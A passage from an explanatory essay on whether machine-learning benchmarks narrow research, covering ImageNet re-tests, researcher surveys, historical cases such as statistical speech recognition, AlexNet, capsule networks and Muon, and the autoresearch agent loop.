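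Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested that suspicion. They built a new ImageNet test set by collecting 10,000 photographs from the same website and period as the originals and hiring workers to check the labels under the original instructions. They also made 2,000 new test images for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures in ten categories. They tested models from about a decade of research on the new images. As mentioned earlier, the new ImageNet test set lowered scores by about five years' worth of progress. The table gives accuracy, with ImageNet models allowed only one guess per image.

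| Model | Original images | New images | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

Every model did worse, but the order barely changed. The relation between old and new accuracy on ImageNet was close to a straight line:

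$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2\%$$

A model that gained 10 points on the original images gained about 11 on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding gain was almost 17 points.

Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop. Chance was too small an effect, since with 10,000 images it would usually change accuracy by at most one point. If the models had adapted to the old test images, accuracy should have dropped most for later models, because researchers had been tuning against those images for longer, but it dropped least for them. The remaining explanation is that the new images were slightly harder. When the researchers used only the easiest new images, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the original test.

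Similar evidence comes from Kaggle, a company that runs machine-learning competitions. Contestants see their scores on a public test set while they work, and a separate, secret set decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the two rankings in more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), which otherwise emphasizes guarding test data, calls this result deeply surprising.

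Results for automatic tuning are slightly less reassuring. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) looked for cases in which further tuning improved the score on the validation data but selected settings that performed worse on new data. It found at least some of this effect in about 40% of tuning runs.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives one likely reason why reusing a test set rarely leads to worst-case overfitting. If a hundred models make nearly the same mistakes, comparing them reveals little more about the test set than comparing two. This is awkward for critics who worry about both narrowing and unreliable scores, because a field that converges on one kind of model may overfit its benchmarks more slowly.

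The ImageNet and Kaggle results strongly support the defenders of benchmarks. Years of competition on the same images produced models that were also better at recognizing other images, and the large gains persisted. The evidence is weaker for very small gains. PNASNet's original lead of 0.4 points over NASNet disappeared on the new images, although a test of 10,000 images is too small to show reliably which of two such similar models is better.

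The new test images also can't show why a model improved. Recht and colleagues tested finished models, whereas Melis and Musgrave and their colleagues tested whether improvements came from the new idea or from extra tuning. Results on new data can't separate the two, because an LSTM with better settings would have done better on new text as well. The poor result for Fisher vectors is not a fair measure of that method either, because the version that Recht and colleagues wrote was 17 points less accurate than the published one when allowed five guesses.

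### Rankings that change with the task

Testing methods on new data of the same kind changes their rankings much less than testing them on different tasks. *The Benchmark Lottery* shows that, for several widely used sets of benchmarks, the choice of tasks can significantly change how methods compare.

In the metric-learning results, for example, contrastive loss ranked first among the 14 methods on birds, ninth on cars and tenth on products. If everyone had tested only on birds, they would have had little reason to replace it, although its result on cars alone would have made it look clearly out of date.

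Averaging over many tasks helps, but somebody still has to choose the tasks and their weights. This choice excludes methods more directly than overfitting does. Even when every score is accurate, a method that would be the best choice for some purpose can disappear because the standard tests don't include that purpose.

### Real gains, false gains and variety

DeepScaleR's gain on AIME 2024 is real but may be less important than it looks. According to Hochlehnert and colleagues, it solved 9.0 percentage points more of the exam than its starting model when each had one attempt per problem. With ten attempts, the difference in problems solved at least once was only 0.2 points. On that exam, the training mostly made the model more reliable at finding answers it could already find. On AIME 2025, the difference with ten attempts was 2.2 points.

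The 2025 survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* describes a wider dispute over this question. Some researchers find that reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the model already had, while others find that long enough training produces new ways of solving problems. Even if the first group is right, a more reliable first answer helps anyone who asks a question only once, so the training might improve a product considerably even though it would be a small scientific advance.

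False gains don't always reduce variety. Metric-learning researchers invented many different training rules between 2016 and 2019, partly because each new one seemed to be a big improvement. Some might have stopped looking for new rules if they had known how well contrastive loss still worked. The range of research was still fairly narrow, though, since most of the rules trained similar networks on the same few datasets.

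In recommendation research, false gains probably did reduce the variety of methods. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues warn that when researchers compare a new neural network only with other neural networks, a weak baseline can pass from paper to paper. Simple methods based on similar users or on graphs then drop out of the comparison while they are still competitive. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues showed on the same shared datasets that the simple methods had been better all along, so the datasets did not cause the problem.

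## Surveys, interviews and readings of papers

Counts of papers and re-runs of experiments show what researchers did, but not why. To find out why, one has to ask them or look at how they justify their work.

### What language researchers think of benchmarks

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, on 32 statements about their field. Of the respondents who took a side on the statement "Currently, the field focuses too much on optimizing performance on benchmarks," 88% agreed at least weakly.

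The results cover 327 people who had recently co-authored at least two papers at the field's main conferences, about 5% of those who qualified. Americans were overrepresented, 73% of respondents were academics, and 37% had heard about the survey on Twitter. Even so, self-selection alone probably doesn't explain the 88% agreement. If the field were evenly divided, people who agreed would have to have been about seven times as likely to respond as people who disagreed, which is hard to believe because the survey also covered ethics, regulation and the risk of catastrophe.

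Respondents also guessed what share of the others would agree with each statement. For the benchmark statement the average guess was 65%, and Michael and colleagues conclude that the community greatly overestimates its own belief in benchmarks. But the guesses tended to stay near the middle whatever the subject:

| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
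| Researchers should draw more on neighboring sciences | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on scaling up models | 72% | 58% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language | 51% | 49% |
| Better data and accuracy could solve the main ethical problems | 25% | 47% |
| Scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem | 17% | 47% |

People who are unsure tend to guess close to half, which can make any large majority look like a hidden one. The guess of 65% is also still a majority, so the typical respondent did not feel alone in disliking the focus on benchmarks. A better explanation for its persistence is that researchers who need a paper this year have to compete for scores, even if all their colleagues dislike the focus too.

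The statement was about the field, so respondents could agree with it while thinking their own work was fine. They could also agree without wanting to abolish benchmarks. When asked where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from, 33% chose "problem formulation and task design", more than any other answer. Designing a task often means building a benchmark for it. The survey ran in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released, and opinions may have changed a lot since then.

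### Values in highly cited papers

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, studied what researchers present as good about their work. They took the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence, and marked every quality presented as desirable.

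Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalization (working well on new data or tasks) in 89%, building on past work in 88%, and novelty in 77%. Sixty-eight percent mentioned no need in society that the work might serve, and only one paper discussed possible harms.

The 96% figure is less damning than it sounds, because a paper counted if even one sentence appealed to performance. Birhane and colleagues print ten randomly chosen sentences that they marked for performance. One is a complaint that a method with "impressive empirical performance" needs hundreds of graphics processors for days. Another is a suggestion to find out why a certain combination of assumptions works so well, which is a question critics of benchmark chasing would like researchers to ask. People who invent a method in any applied field usually mention that it works. The figure shows that almost all the papers used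 performance as part of their case, but not that it outweighed everything else.

The papers' claims of novelty are more informative. Most emphasized a new method or theoretical result. Very few based their case on applying an existing method to a new area, and the papers rarely criticized the datasets or goals of earlier work. This is some evidence that the field discourages people from questioning its benchmarks. It fits less well with the claim that the field discourages new methods, although authors can describe a small tweak as novel.

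All 100 papers were also very successful. Without a matching set of obscure or rejected papers, we can't tell whether emphasizing performance helped them succeed or whether papers in general do the same. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) started with a sample of 100 abstracts and identified ten common values. Performance was one of them, but so were simplicity and understanding a phenomenon.

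### Interviews and recollections

Koch and Peterson base their argument that benchmarks helped create a monoculture mainly on 45 long interviews. They spoke to the officials who introduced benchmarks at DARPA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to inventors of important algorithms, and to the first organizers of ICML. To cover recent years, they interviewed researchers and managers at companies such as Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Apple, along with some prominent critics of deep learning.

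These pivotal figures are well placed to explain why the field adopted benchmarks. They can tell us less about exclusion, because most of them did well. Somebody who left AI in 2014 because reviewers had lost interest in their method could tell us more, but a search for pivotal figures is unlikely to find that person.

Some of the older testimony that Koch and Peterson collected reflects poorly on the time before benchmarks. Edward Feigenbaum, who pioneered programs that apply rules gathered from human experts, recalled in 1989 that outsiders saw DARPA's funding as divided between "in" and "out" groups, with students of a few famous professors in the "in" group. A history commissioned by DARPA describes a "code of silence" among grant holders, who avoided embarrassing one another in front of the program manager. The manager therefore judged projects partly by how nervous the speakers seemed.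 An unknown researcher with a strange idea would probably have had a better chance on a public leaderboard.

Orr and Kang worked from documents instead of interviews. Their account of the Netflix Prize shows that a contest open to everyone can still have a very narrow aim. More than 50,000 people from 186 countries took part, and some recalled refreshing the leaderboard in the final hours. The winners combined 104 algorithms to improve Netflix's rating predictions by 10%, and received $1 million. Netflix never used their program, because the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort". By then the company had also moved into streaming and could see what people watched, so predicting their ratings mattered less.

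Competition can also be enjoyable. Campolo cites a 2015 talk in which Mark Liberman, a linguist who has written about the history of benchmarks, compared repeated training and testing to a gambling game and called it "addictive". If Liberman is right, researchers would keep chasing scores to some extent even if reviewers and employers stopped rewarding high scores. That would also help explain how 88% of a field can disapprove of benchmark chasing while many of them presumably do it.

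### Reviewers who want a record

Church and Kordoni (2022), in *Emerging Trends*, blame the chase for state-of-the-art results on a lack of leadership and "iffy reviewing processes". Birhane and colleagues report that some reviewers consider such a result noteworthy or even necessary. These complaints come from experienced researchers and don't measure how often reviewers reject a paper for lacking a state-of-the-art result.

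*Position* offers a plausible explanation, which is that reviewers are short of time and a benchmark score is easier to check than the promise of an idea. Adding reviewers won't fix this if they all take the same shortcut. Suppose each of three reviewers misjudges 30% of papers. The majority will be wrong about 22% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 30% of the time, the same as a single reviewer, if they all make the same mistakes.

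*Position*'s example of the problem is the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones. The inventors did not claim that their images were better than those from existing methods. One reviewer thought the paper might not be strong enough for the conference, but it became one of the most cited in machine learning. The example is weak, because the conference accepted the paper and the reviewer's quoted remark doesn't mention scores. If anything, it shows that a paper could be accepted without a record score.

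Some venues have adopted other criteria. According to *Position*, the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* judges papers on significance and correctness, not on novelty thresholds or benchmark gains. Researchers can submit work there that sets no record, but this doesn't show that reviewers elsewhere have changed. A ban on rejecting papers for missing the state of the art might have little effect, since reviewers could object to "weak experiments" instead.

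One could test whether such a rule works by comparing a conference's decisions before and after adopting it, separately for papers with and without record scores. Comparing the journal's acceptance rate with a conference's would be misleading, because authors without record scores have a good reason to choose the journal.

### What benchmarks leave out

*Position* bases its main argument on exaptation, a term from biology for a trait that evolved for one purpose and later serves another. For example, bones in the mammalian ear once formed part of the jaw. Research ideas can also find a second use, but only if somebody preserves them until then. *Position* argues that judging work mainly by benchmarks imposes an "exaptation tax", because it makes ideas whose value isn't yet visible less likely to survive.

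One of its examples is U-Net, a 2015 network for outlining structures in medical images, which others later used as the core of image generators. But U-Net was useful in medicine from the start, so it didn't need protection from benchmarks. The argument applies better to ideas without a successful first use.

*Position* is more persuasive about research on whether AI systems are safe or interpretable. Whether a photograph contains a bird has a right answer before anyone builds a classifier, but people still disagree about what would make a system safe. If researchers compete over a safety score too early, they may make rapid progress toward whichever definition caught on first. This argument holds even if benchmarks worked well in the past, and *Position* grants that they were extraordinarily effective for building capable systems.

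Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, are more concerned with who benefits. A record score brings prestige, citations and trust, and as competitive systems become more expensive, these rewards go increasingly to rich labs. They argue that this harms smaller labs and narrows the directions research can take. They also cite a review of 445 language model benchmarks, more than half of which used a disputed definition of what they were measuring or had no definition.

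Some of their most striking cases are about misleading scores rather than narrowing. OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, but neither OpenAI nor the benchmark's maker disclosed the funding until OpenAI had announced a model with a high score on the benchmark. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said the results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit".

Published criticism of benchmarks is growing quickly. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* gathered about 100 critical works from 2014 to 2024, more than half of them from 2023 or later. Since the review included only works that mainly discuss benchmarks' shortcomings, it can't show how many researchers share these views.

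In defense of benchmarks, Hardt (2024), in *The emerging science of benchmarks*, calls them the "keystone" of the machine-learning community. David Donoho gives a fuller defense, which *Position* summarizes. He argues that shared data, shared code and open competition let researchers compare and build on each other's work with very little coordination, which he calls "frictionless reproducibility". This should also help unusual methods, because an outsider can test one without first collecting a dataset.

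*Position* replies that an established method comes with years of tuned settings and specialized software, much of which a newcomer has to recreate just to get a comparable score. This handicap can be large, as the LSTM's gains from tuning showed. But Donoho's point that benchmarks make a new method easier to test still holds, even if they also make it harder for the method to look good at first.

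### Projects that nobody began

Testimony is good evidence of the incentives researchers think they face. These beliefs matter even when they are wrong. Michael and colleagues give the example of a young researcher who avoids an important topic because they expect reviewers to dislike it. The topic then goes unstudied whether or not the reviewers would have objected.

People can't report ideas that never occurred to them, and the evidence mostly leaves out those who gave up on research. Michael and colleagues surveyed people who had published recently, and Birhane and colleagues read famous papers. Asking doctoral students every year which projects they had dropped, and why, would recover some of the missing evidence, especially if the survey kept following those who left the field.

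*Position* concedes that nobody can observe the innovations that were lost, and that all of its examples eventually succeeded. It compares the situation to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will turn out to be essential. The analogy is imperfect, because conservationists can usually name the species that have disappeared. The argument is a reasonable one for spending something on unfashionable methods, but it doesn't show how much to spend.

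Two of the reforms that *Position* proposes could provide some of the missing evidence. A conference could rank papers separately for novelty and for benchmark performance, and accept the best from each list. It could also choose at random among papers of nearly equal merit. Researchers could then follow the papers accepted only through the novelty list or random choice, and see how many turned out to be important.

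## Historical cases of unconventional methods

Four cases help test the claim that benchmark chasing excludes unconventional methods: speech recognition, the 2012 ImageNet contest, capsule networks and the optimizer Muon. Each involved a method that was unusual at the time, and benchmark scores affected what happened to it.

### Statistics against rules in speech recognition

In the 1970s, most speech researchers believed that a machine needed a lot of knowledge about language to recognize speech, and they looked down on counting words. In the 2010 obituary *Fred Jelinek*, Liberman recalls a professor at MIT's AI lab teaching students that "if you need to count higher than one, you've made a mistake."

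IBM started a speech group in 1972 and soon put Frederick Jelinek, an information theorist, in charge. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, gives an odd reason for the company's interest. IBM feared that computers would soon be fast enough for every existing use, and speech recognition promised to need many more of them. The group treated recognition as a guess about probabilities:

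$$\hat{W} = \arg\max_{W} P(A \mid W)\,P(W)$$

Here $A$ is the recorded sound and $W$ is a possible string of words. $P(A \mid W)$ is the chance that someone saying those words would produce that sound. IBM estimated it with a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of unseen states that each produce sounds with certain probabilities. $P(W)$ is the chance that anyone would say those words, which IBM estimated by counting how often each word followed the previous two in a collection of text. The program picks the string with the highest product of the two probabilities and doesn't need a hand-written grammar.

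Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built the dictionary for their speech recognition system with more than 150 rules, many of them about pronunciation, according to DARPA's 1987 workshop proceedings, *Speech Recognition*. One rule let the "i" in "Columbia" be either a full vowel or a "y" sound.

The 1987 speech recognition tests of Carnegie Mellon's rules and BBN's hidden Markov model show little about which approach was better, so the case for statistics rests on later tests. Koch and Peterson describe the 1987 tests as a contest that BBN won narrowly, and they write that the statistical model won decisively the next year, when five more teams were invited. But Pallett reports in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* that the two systems were tested differently in 1987. BBN used a system adapted to individual speakers and tested it on four people in March. Carnegie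 Mellon used a system meant for any speaker, which is a harder task, and tested it on ten other people about a month later. The two kinds of system were first tested on the same 300 sentences in June 1988. By then Carnegie Mellon was also reporting results for Sphinx, which itself used hidden Markov models.

Shared tests helped statistical speech recognition, a method that theorists had looked down on. John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's system, told Koch and Peterson that linguists had derided statistical models as "dumb engineering". Schlüter's *Automatic Speech Recognition* lists objections from 1985 to 1993, including that statistical systems had too many parameters and would never work for large vocabularies. Shared tests let researchers check these objections directly. Rule-based systems had problems too, since people had to write all the rules by hand, and the rules left gaps and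 contradicted one another.

But the statistical method was developed outside DARPA's tests. An earlier DARPA speech project, which began in 1971, had included one system based on hidden Markov models, built by two Carnegie Mellon graduate students. Jelinek, who was not a neutral judge, calls it clearly the best, yet the other teams used templates and hand-written rules. IBM attended the project's meetings without competing. Its group measured its own errors constantly, but it had over a decade of company funding and never needed to win an outside contest.

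IBM also kept trying to use linguistics before setting it aside. Jelinek's group tried adding parts of speech to its word predictions, which didn't help. The group still felt sure that grammar would improve the predictions, and in 1987 it paid the University of Lancaster to mark the grammatical structure of a large collection of sentences.

Liberman credits DARPA's tests with making it easier for new groups to enter the field. He also writes that speech recognition became useful through many small improvements over several decades, without any major breakthrough. This is a good answer to the complaint that small gains are wasted effort.

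### When the statistical method became the incumbent

By the mid-1990s, new speech recognition methods had to compete with hidden Markov models. Bourlard (1995), in *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*, argued that researchers had tuned these models for so long that almost any sufficiently new approach would make recognition worse at first, and that insisting on lower error rates would therefore suppress innovation. The same problem arose in the maze experiments, where getting out sometimes required moving away from the goal.

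Bourlard mentions work that eventually improved recognition after raising the error rate, in one case to 130%. Such a number is possible because of how researchers count errors:

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

$S$ is the number of wrong words, $D$ the number of missing words, $I$ the number of extra words and $N$ the number of words actually spoken. If someone says ten words and the program returns 13, all of them wrong, ten count as wrong words and three as extra ones, so the error rate is 130%.

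One unusual approach combined hidden Markov models with neural networks. *Reducing errors by increasing the error rate*, by Morgan, Ellis and colleagues, described such a system for transcribing news broadcasts and appeared in the proceedings of a DARPA workshop. In 2002 DARPA began funding the Novel Approaches project, which looked for alternatives to the standard acoustic measurements. So researchers with unusual methods could still publish and get funding.

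Still, few researchers worked on these hybrids until around 2010, when much larger ones began to clearly outperform the standard systems. Bourlard's explanation probably accounts for some of the delay, but the larger networks also needed computers that nobody had in 1995.

### AlexNet

Neural networks were out of fashion in image recognition too, but low scores don't fully explain why. *Datasets* reproduces a leaderboard from February 1999 for MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits:

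| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Several neural networks combined (boosted LeNet-4) | 0.7% |
| Neural network (LeNet-5) | 0.8% |
| Support vector machine | 0.8% |
| Nearest neighbor, best version | 1.1% |
| Linear classifier, best version | 7.6% |

The test had 10,000 images, so the gap between first and second place was about ten digits. Support vector machines led for a while in the early 2000s, but they were also easier to use. Koch and Peterson explain that training a neural network was slow, required a lot of tuning, and was not guaranteed to find the best solution. When two methods score about the same, it is sensible to pick the more convenient one. The benchmark's weakness was that the digits were too few and too easy to show what neural networks could do with more data.

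The ImageNet competition provided over a million training images. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) reports that nobody entered a deep network in 2010 or 2011, and that only one team did in 2012. That network, later named AlexNet, had a top-5 error of 16.4%, about 10 percentage points below the runner-up. The runner-up's error was close to the 2011 winner's 25.8%, so the rest of the field had made little progress in a year.

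Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe a network with 60 million parameters. Its 1989 ancestor had about 10,000, so AlexNet was some 6,000 times larger. One change that made this practical was the choice of neuron. Training works out how much each parameter contributed to the error by multiplying slopes backward through the layers. Many older networks passed each neuron's input $x$ through a curve that flattens at both ends, such as $\tanh(x)$. AlexNet's neurons instead returned $x$ if it was positive and 0 otherwise. The slopes are

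$$\frac{d}{dx}\tanh(x) = 1 - \tanh^2(x) \qquad\qquad \frac{d}{dx}\max(0,x) = 1 \;\text{ for } x > 0$$

At $x = 3$, the first slope is about 0.01. Across five such neurons in a row, the slopes multiply to about one ten-billionth (ignoring the connection weights), so the early layers learn almost nothing. With the second kind of neuron, the product stays at 1.

The hardware also changed. According to the University of Toronto's *Neural net behind Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel Prize to be preserved*, Krizhevsky programmed the network on a single computer with two NVIDIA graphics cards, then spent a year adjusting and retraining it. Researchers had shown only a few years earlier that such cards could greatly speed up neural network training. The dataset was just as new, and it depended on about 49,000 online workers who had labeled photographs.

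AlexNet is strong evidence that a public score can win acceptance for an unfashionable method. Hinton, LeCun and the neural-network researcher Yoshua Bengio later wrote that mainstream researchers had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks until the ImageNet contest. Three people with one computer then persuaded the field within about two years. Peer review probably would not have done this so quickly.

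The ImageNet contest could reward neural networks only after the necessary chips and data existed. In the decade before that, benchmark scores gave researchers little reason to keep working on neural networks, and a small group continued largely out of conviction. Hinton was also an established professor who could attract students to an unpopular subject. Koch and Peterson add that neural networks were making similar progress on other image and language tasks, so the approach might well have become dominant without ImageNet, perhaps a few years later.

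### Capsule networks and the hardware lottery

In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker writes that an idea wins the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks won when chips designed for video games turned out to be good at multiplying large matrices. Hooker worries about the ideas that lose, and gives capsule networks as one example.

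Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton introduced a working capsule network in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (2017). An ordinary convolutional network is good at detecting a nose and a mouth in a picture but tends to lose information about how they are arranged. A capsule is a group of neurons that represents one part or object, along with properties such as its position and tilt. The nose and mouth capsules each predict where the face should be. If the predictions agree, the network strengthens both capsules' connections to the face capsule. It repeats this comparison and adjustment a few times for every image.

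The capsule network had an error rate of 0.25% on MNIST, compared with 0.39% for the conventional network that Sabour and colleagues built as a baseline. It was also better at separating overlapping digits. But its error rate was 10.6% on the small color photographs of CIFAR-10, when the best conventional networks were already below 4%.

In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google explained part of the difficulty. Capsule operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on the specialized chips that researchers use for training, because engineers had tuned the software for a few standard operations. Barham and Isard complained that systems researchers were busy speeding up five-year-old benchmarks. If they are right, one group's benchmark chasing can handicap another group's ideas without anyone comparing the ideas.

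Slow software also lowers a method's score indirectly, because the method's inventors can't tune it as much. Suppose (with invented numbers) that researchers can train a conventional network 50 times a week, but an equally good capsule network only five times. If scores vary across settings with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 50 runs will beat the mean score by 2.25 points on average, and the best of five by 1.16. The capsule network would seem about a point worse, which is more than many published improvements.

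Capsule networks never got a fair test on large problems, but they are a poor example of benchmarks suppressing a superior method. Jindong Gu, Volker Tresp and Han Hu compared them with convolutional networks under conditions where they were supposed to excel, and found that capsules were no more robust (*Capsule Network is not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, 2021). The original capsule paper also got into a leading conference and attracted many followers despite its poor CIFAR-10 result, though a less famous inventor might have had more trouble.

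### The NanoGPT speedrun and Muon

In 2024 the researcher Keller Jordan started the NanoGPT speedrun, a race to train a small language model. Contestants train a model on eight NVIDIA H100 chips until its average error on a fixed sample of web text falls to 3.28. The error is a logarithm, so at this target the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among $e^{3.28} \approx 27$ equally likely word fragments. The starting program took 45 minutes to reach the target.

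By October 2024, better settings and a few changes to the design had reduced this to 31.4 minutes. Jordan then replaced the AdamW optimizer for most of the network with a new one, Muon, and the time fell to 24.9 minutes. Muon is one of the matrix optimizers described earlier. If the matrix $M$ is the running average of recent adjustments to a layer, one can split it into directions and strengths:

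$$M = U\Sigma V^{\top} \qquad\qquad \text{Muon's update} \approx -\eta\, U V^{\top}$$

The diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ contains the strengths, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Muon drops $\Sigma$, which makes all the strengths about equal. For example, directions with strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1 would all have strengths near 1. Jordan and colleagues suggest that this helps because some weak directions matter for learning and would otherwise have almost no effect.

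Calculating the split exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates the result with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, which graphics chips do best. Muon therefore had the advantage, described in Hooker's "The Hardware Lottery", of suiting the hardware already available.

The race also guarded against badly tuned baselines, which had made earlier optimizers look better than they were, because anyone who suspected a poor baseline could tune the old method and take back the record. Jordan published Muon in a blog post rather than a reviewed paper, so its first users came to it through the record and the code.

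Muon's success on small models didn't guarantee that it would work on large ones. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K2, had to change how Muon sized its updates, and later added a fix to stop some values inside the network from growing out of control. Researchers also disagree about how much of Muon's advantage remains in larger models. PyTorch, the most widely used software for training neural networks, added Muon in 2025. The program that autoresearch gave its agents to improve in 2026 already trained most of the network with Muon, which had been an unusual method in 2024.

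Muon is strong evidence that a race on one number can produce more than trivial tweaks. It was an easy case, though, because it broke the record as soon as Jordan tried it and was related to Shampoo, a matrix optimizer from 2018. A method that needed two years of slower runs before it produced a faster one would have had no place in the speedrun's list of records.

### The defense by Hardt, Donoho and Recht

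The leading defenders of benchmarks don't deny the critics' complaints. Hardt (2025) begins *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* by listing them, including the charge that benchmarks stifle creative research. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he follows a similar list with "All of this is true." He argues that benchmarks worked anyway and that the rankings they produce are surprisingly dependable.

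Models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, and their ImageNet ranking carries over to many other datasets. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web images to resemble ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main ImageNet models on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. If rankings carry over this well, a method that does worse than its rivals on a good benchmark will probably do worse elsewhere too, and researchers give up little by dropping it.

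This argument is convincing for comparisons between neural networks but weaker for comparisons between whole families of methods. The ImageNot comparison covered designs from the ImageNet era, which researchers had developed for similar chips. Between MNIST and ImageNet, neural networks went from roughly level with support vector machines to far ahead of the older methods. A ranking that holds across datasets of the same size can change when there is a hundred times more data.

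Benjamin Recht, who led the ImageNet re-test, agrees with Donoho that benchmarks let anyone test an idea easily. In *Benchmarking Culture*, Recht (2026) says the ImageNet contest is "why we use neural networks today instead of other methods", though he jokes about giving a single cause for it. He also points out that machine learning has no place for a paper claiming that something can't be predicted, because some high-school student will change the setup slightly and prove it wrong. By the same reasoning, a low score shows only that nobody has made a method work yet, but a researcher with one year of funding will understandably take it as proof that the method doesn't work.

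The claim that "anyone can try anything" is less true when trying is expensive. AlexNet needed one computer, and an attempt at the speedrun record costs a few dollars in rented chips, but leading language models cost far more to train. François Chollet, a prominent AI researcher, told Koch and Peterson that the price of a training run had risen from $1 million to $100 million. An anonymous scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computing power at least guarantees some improvement, whereas intellectual breakthroughs are unpredictable. Outsiders can still propose new designs, but only a few companies can afford to test them at full size.

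The claim that scores settle disputes quickly fits speech recognition and ImageNet well. In both, researchers had disagreed for much longer than the few years it took shared tests to change their minds. Capsule networks are the exception, because their scores could not show whether the idea or the software was at fault.

Hardt himself doubts that newer benchmarks will be as decisive. Benchmarks that combine many tasks become more sensitive to irrelevant changes as the tasks become more varied, and adding a few weak models can change the order at the top. Language models may also have seen similar questions in training, so a worse model can score higher because its training prepared it better for the test. Hardt proposes training every model on the same practice material before testing. Recht goes further and expects customers to decide which generative AI systems are best, without relying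 on leaderboards.

### Ideas that never recovered

Three of these four cases are well known because the methods succeeded. The fourth, capsule networks, is well known largely because of Hinton. A method that scored badly in 1995 and whose last specialist retired in 2005 would not appear in any history of AI, however good it might have become.

We can't infer from the successes alone how many good methods were lost. Suppose researchers abandon or neglect 100 unusual methods, ten of which would eventually have beaten the leading one. Five of the ten find a patron and recover, and the other five disappear. Historians will see five recoveries and 95 failures. They would see the same thing if only five of the methods had been any good and all five had recovered, so they can't tell whether half of the good ideas were lost or none were.

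The recoveries suggest that a neglected method needs supporters who can ignore other people's rankings for ten years or more. Statistical speech recognition had IBM, and neural networks had a few stubborn professors and their students. Some good ideas probably lacked such support, but nobody knows how many.

One way to find out would be to test methods that lost. Contest records list the entries that came last as well as first, so researchers could pick a sample of losing methods without knowing what became of them, then run them on modern chips with as much tuning as the winners got. This would still be a little unfair to the losing methods, because it would test them as their inventors left them, without the years of improvement that the winners received.

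## Experiments on variety in automated research loops

An automated research loop can record every idea an agent tries, including the failures that histories leave out. Researchers can then see directly whether the ideas become more alike as the agent tries to raise its score.

### How autoresearch works

The loop that popularized the approach is *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy designed to run overnight on a single graphics processor. It has three main files. One prepares the data and calculates the score, and neither the agent nor the user changes it. Another is a complete program for training a small language model, and the agent can change anything in it, from the size of the network to the optimizer. The last contains instructions to the agent in ordinary English, which the user can rewrite. Each round then goes as follows:

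1. The agent edits the training program.
2. The edited program trains a model for exactly five minutes.
3. The fixed code measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen. The score is in bits per byte, roughly how much information a computer would need to store each character of the text with the model's help, so lower is better.
4. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it goes back to the previous version.

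According to the announcement quoted in *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* (Garry's List), the agent saves each accepted edit as a new version of the program, so improvements accumulate.

The loop runs about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night. Because every run lasts five minutes, the user can directly compare changes such as a larger network and a new learning rate, though not with results from someone else's faster chip. Karpathy describes the design as "One GPU, one file, one metric." This makes the loop easy to follow, but the loop scores every edit on the same validation text, and a change that helps only in longer training runs will look like a failure.

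### Different code, similar ideas

*Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapted autoresearch to four tasks and ran it for hundreds of rounds, mostly with Claude Opus 4.7 as the agent.

| Task | In-loop score | Held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| Train a small language model from scratch | Error on validation text | Two other collections of text |
| Teach a model to follow instructions | How often a judge prefers its answers | MMLU and a test of following exact instructions |
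| Train a model on school mathematics | GSM8K | Harder mathematics and school science questions |
| Improve the prompts given to a fixed model | School science questions | Harder science and common-sense questions |

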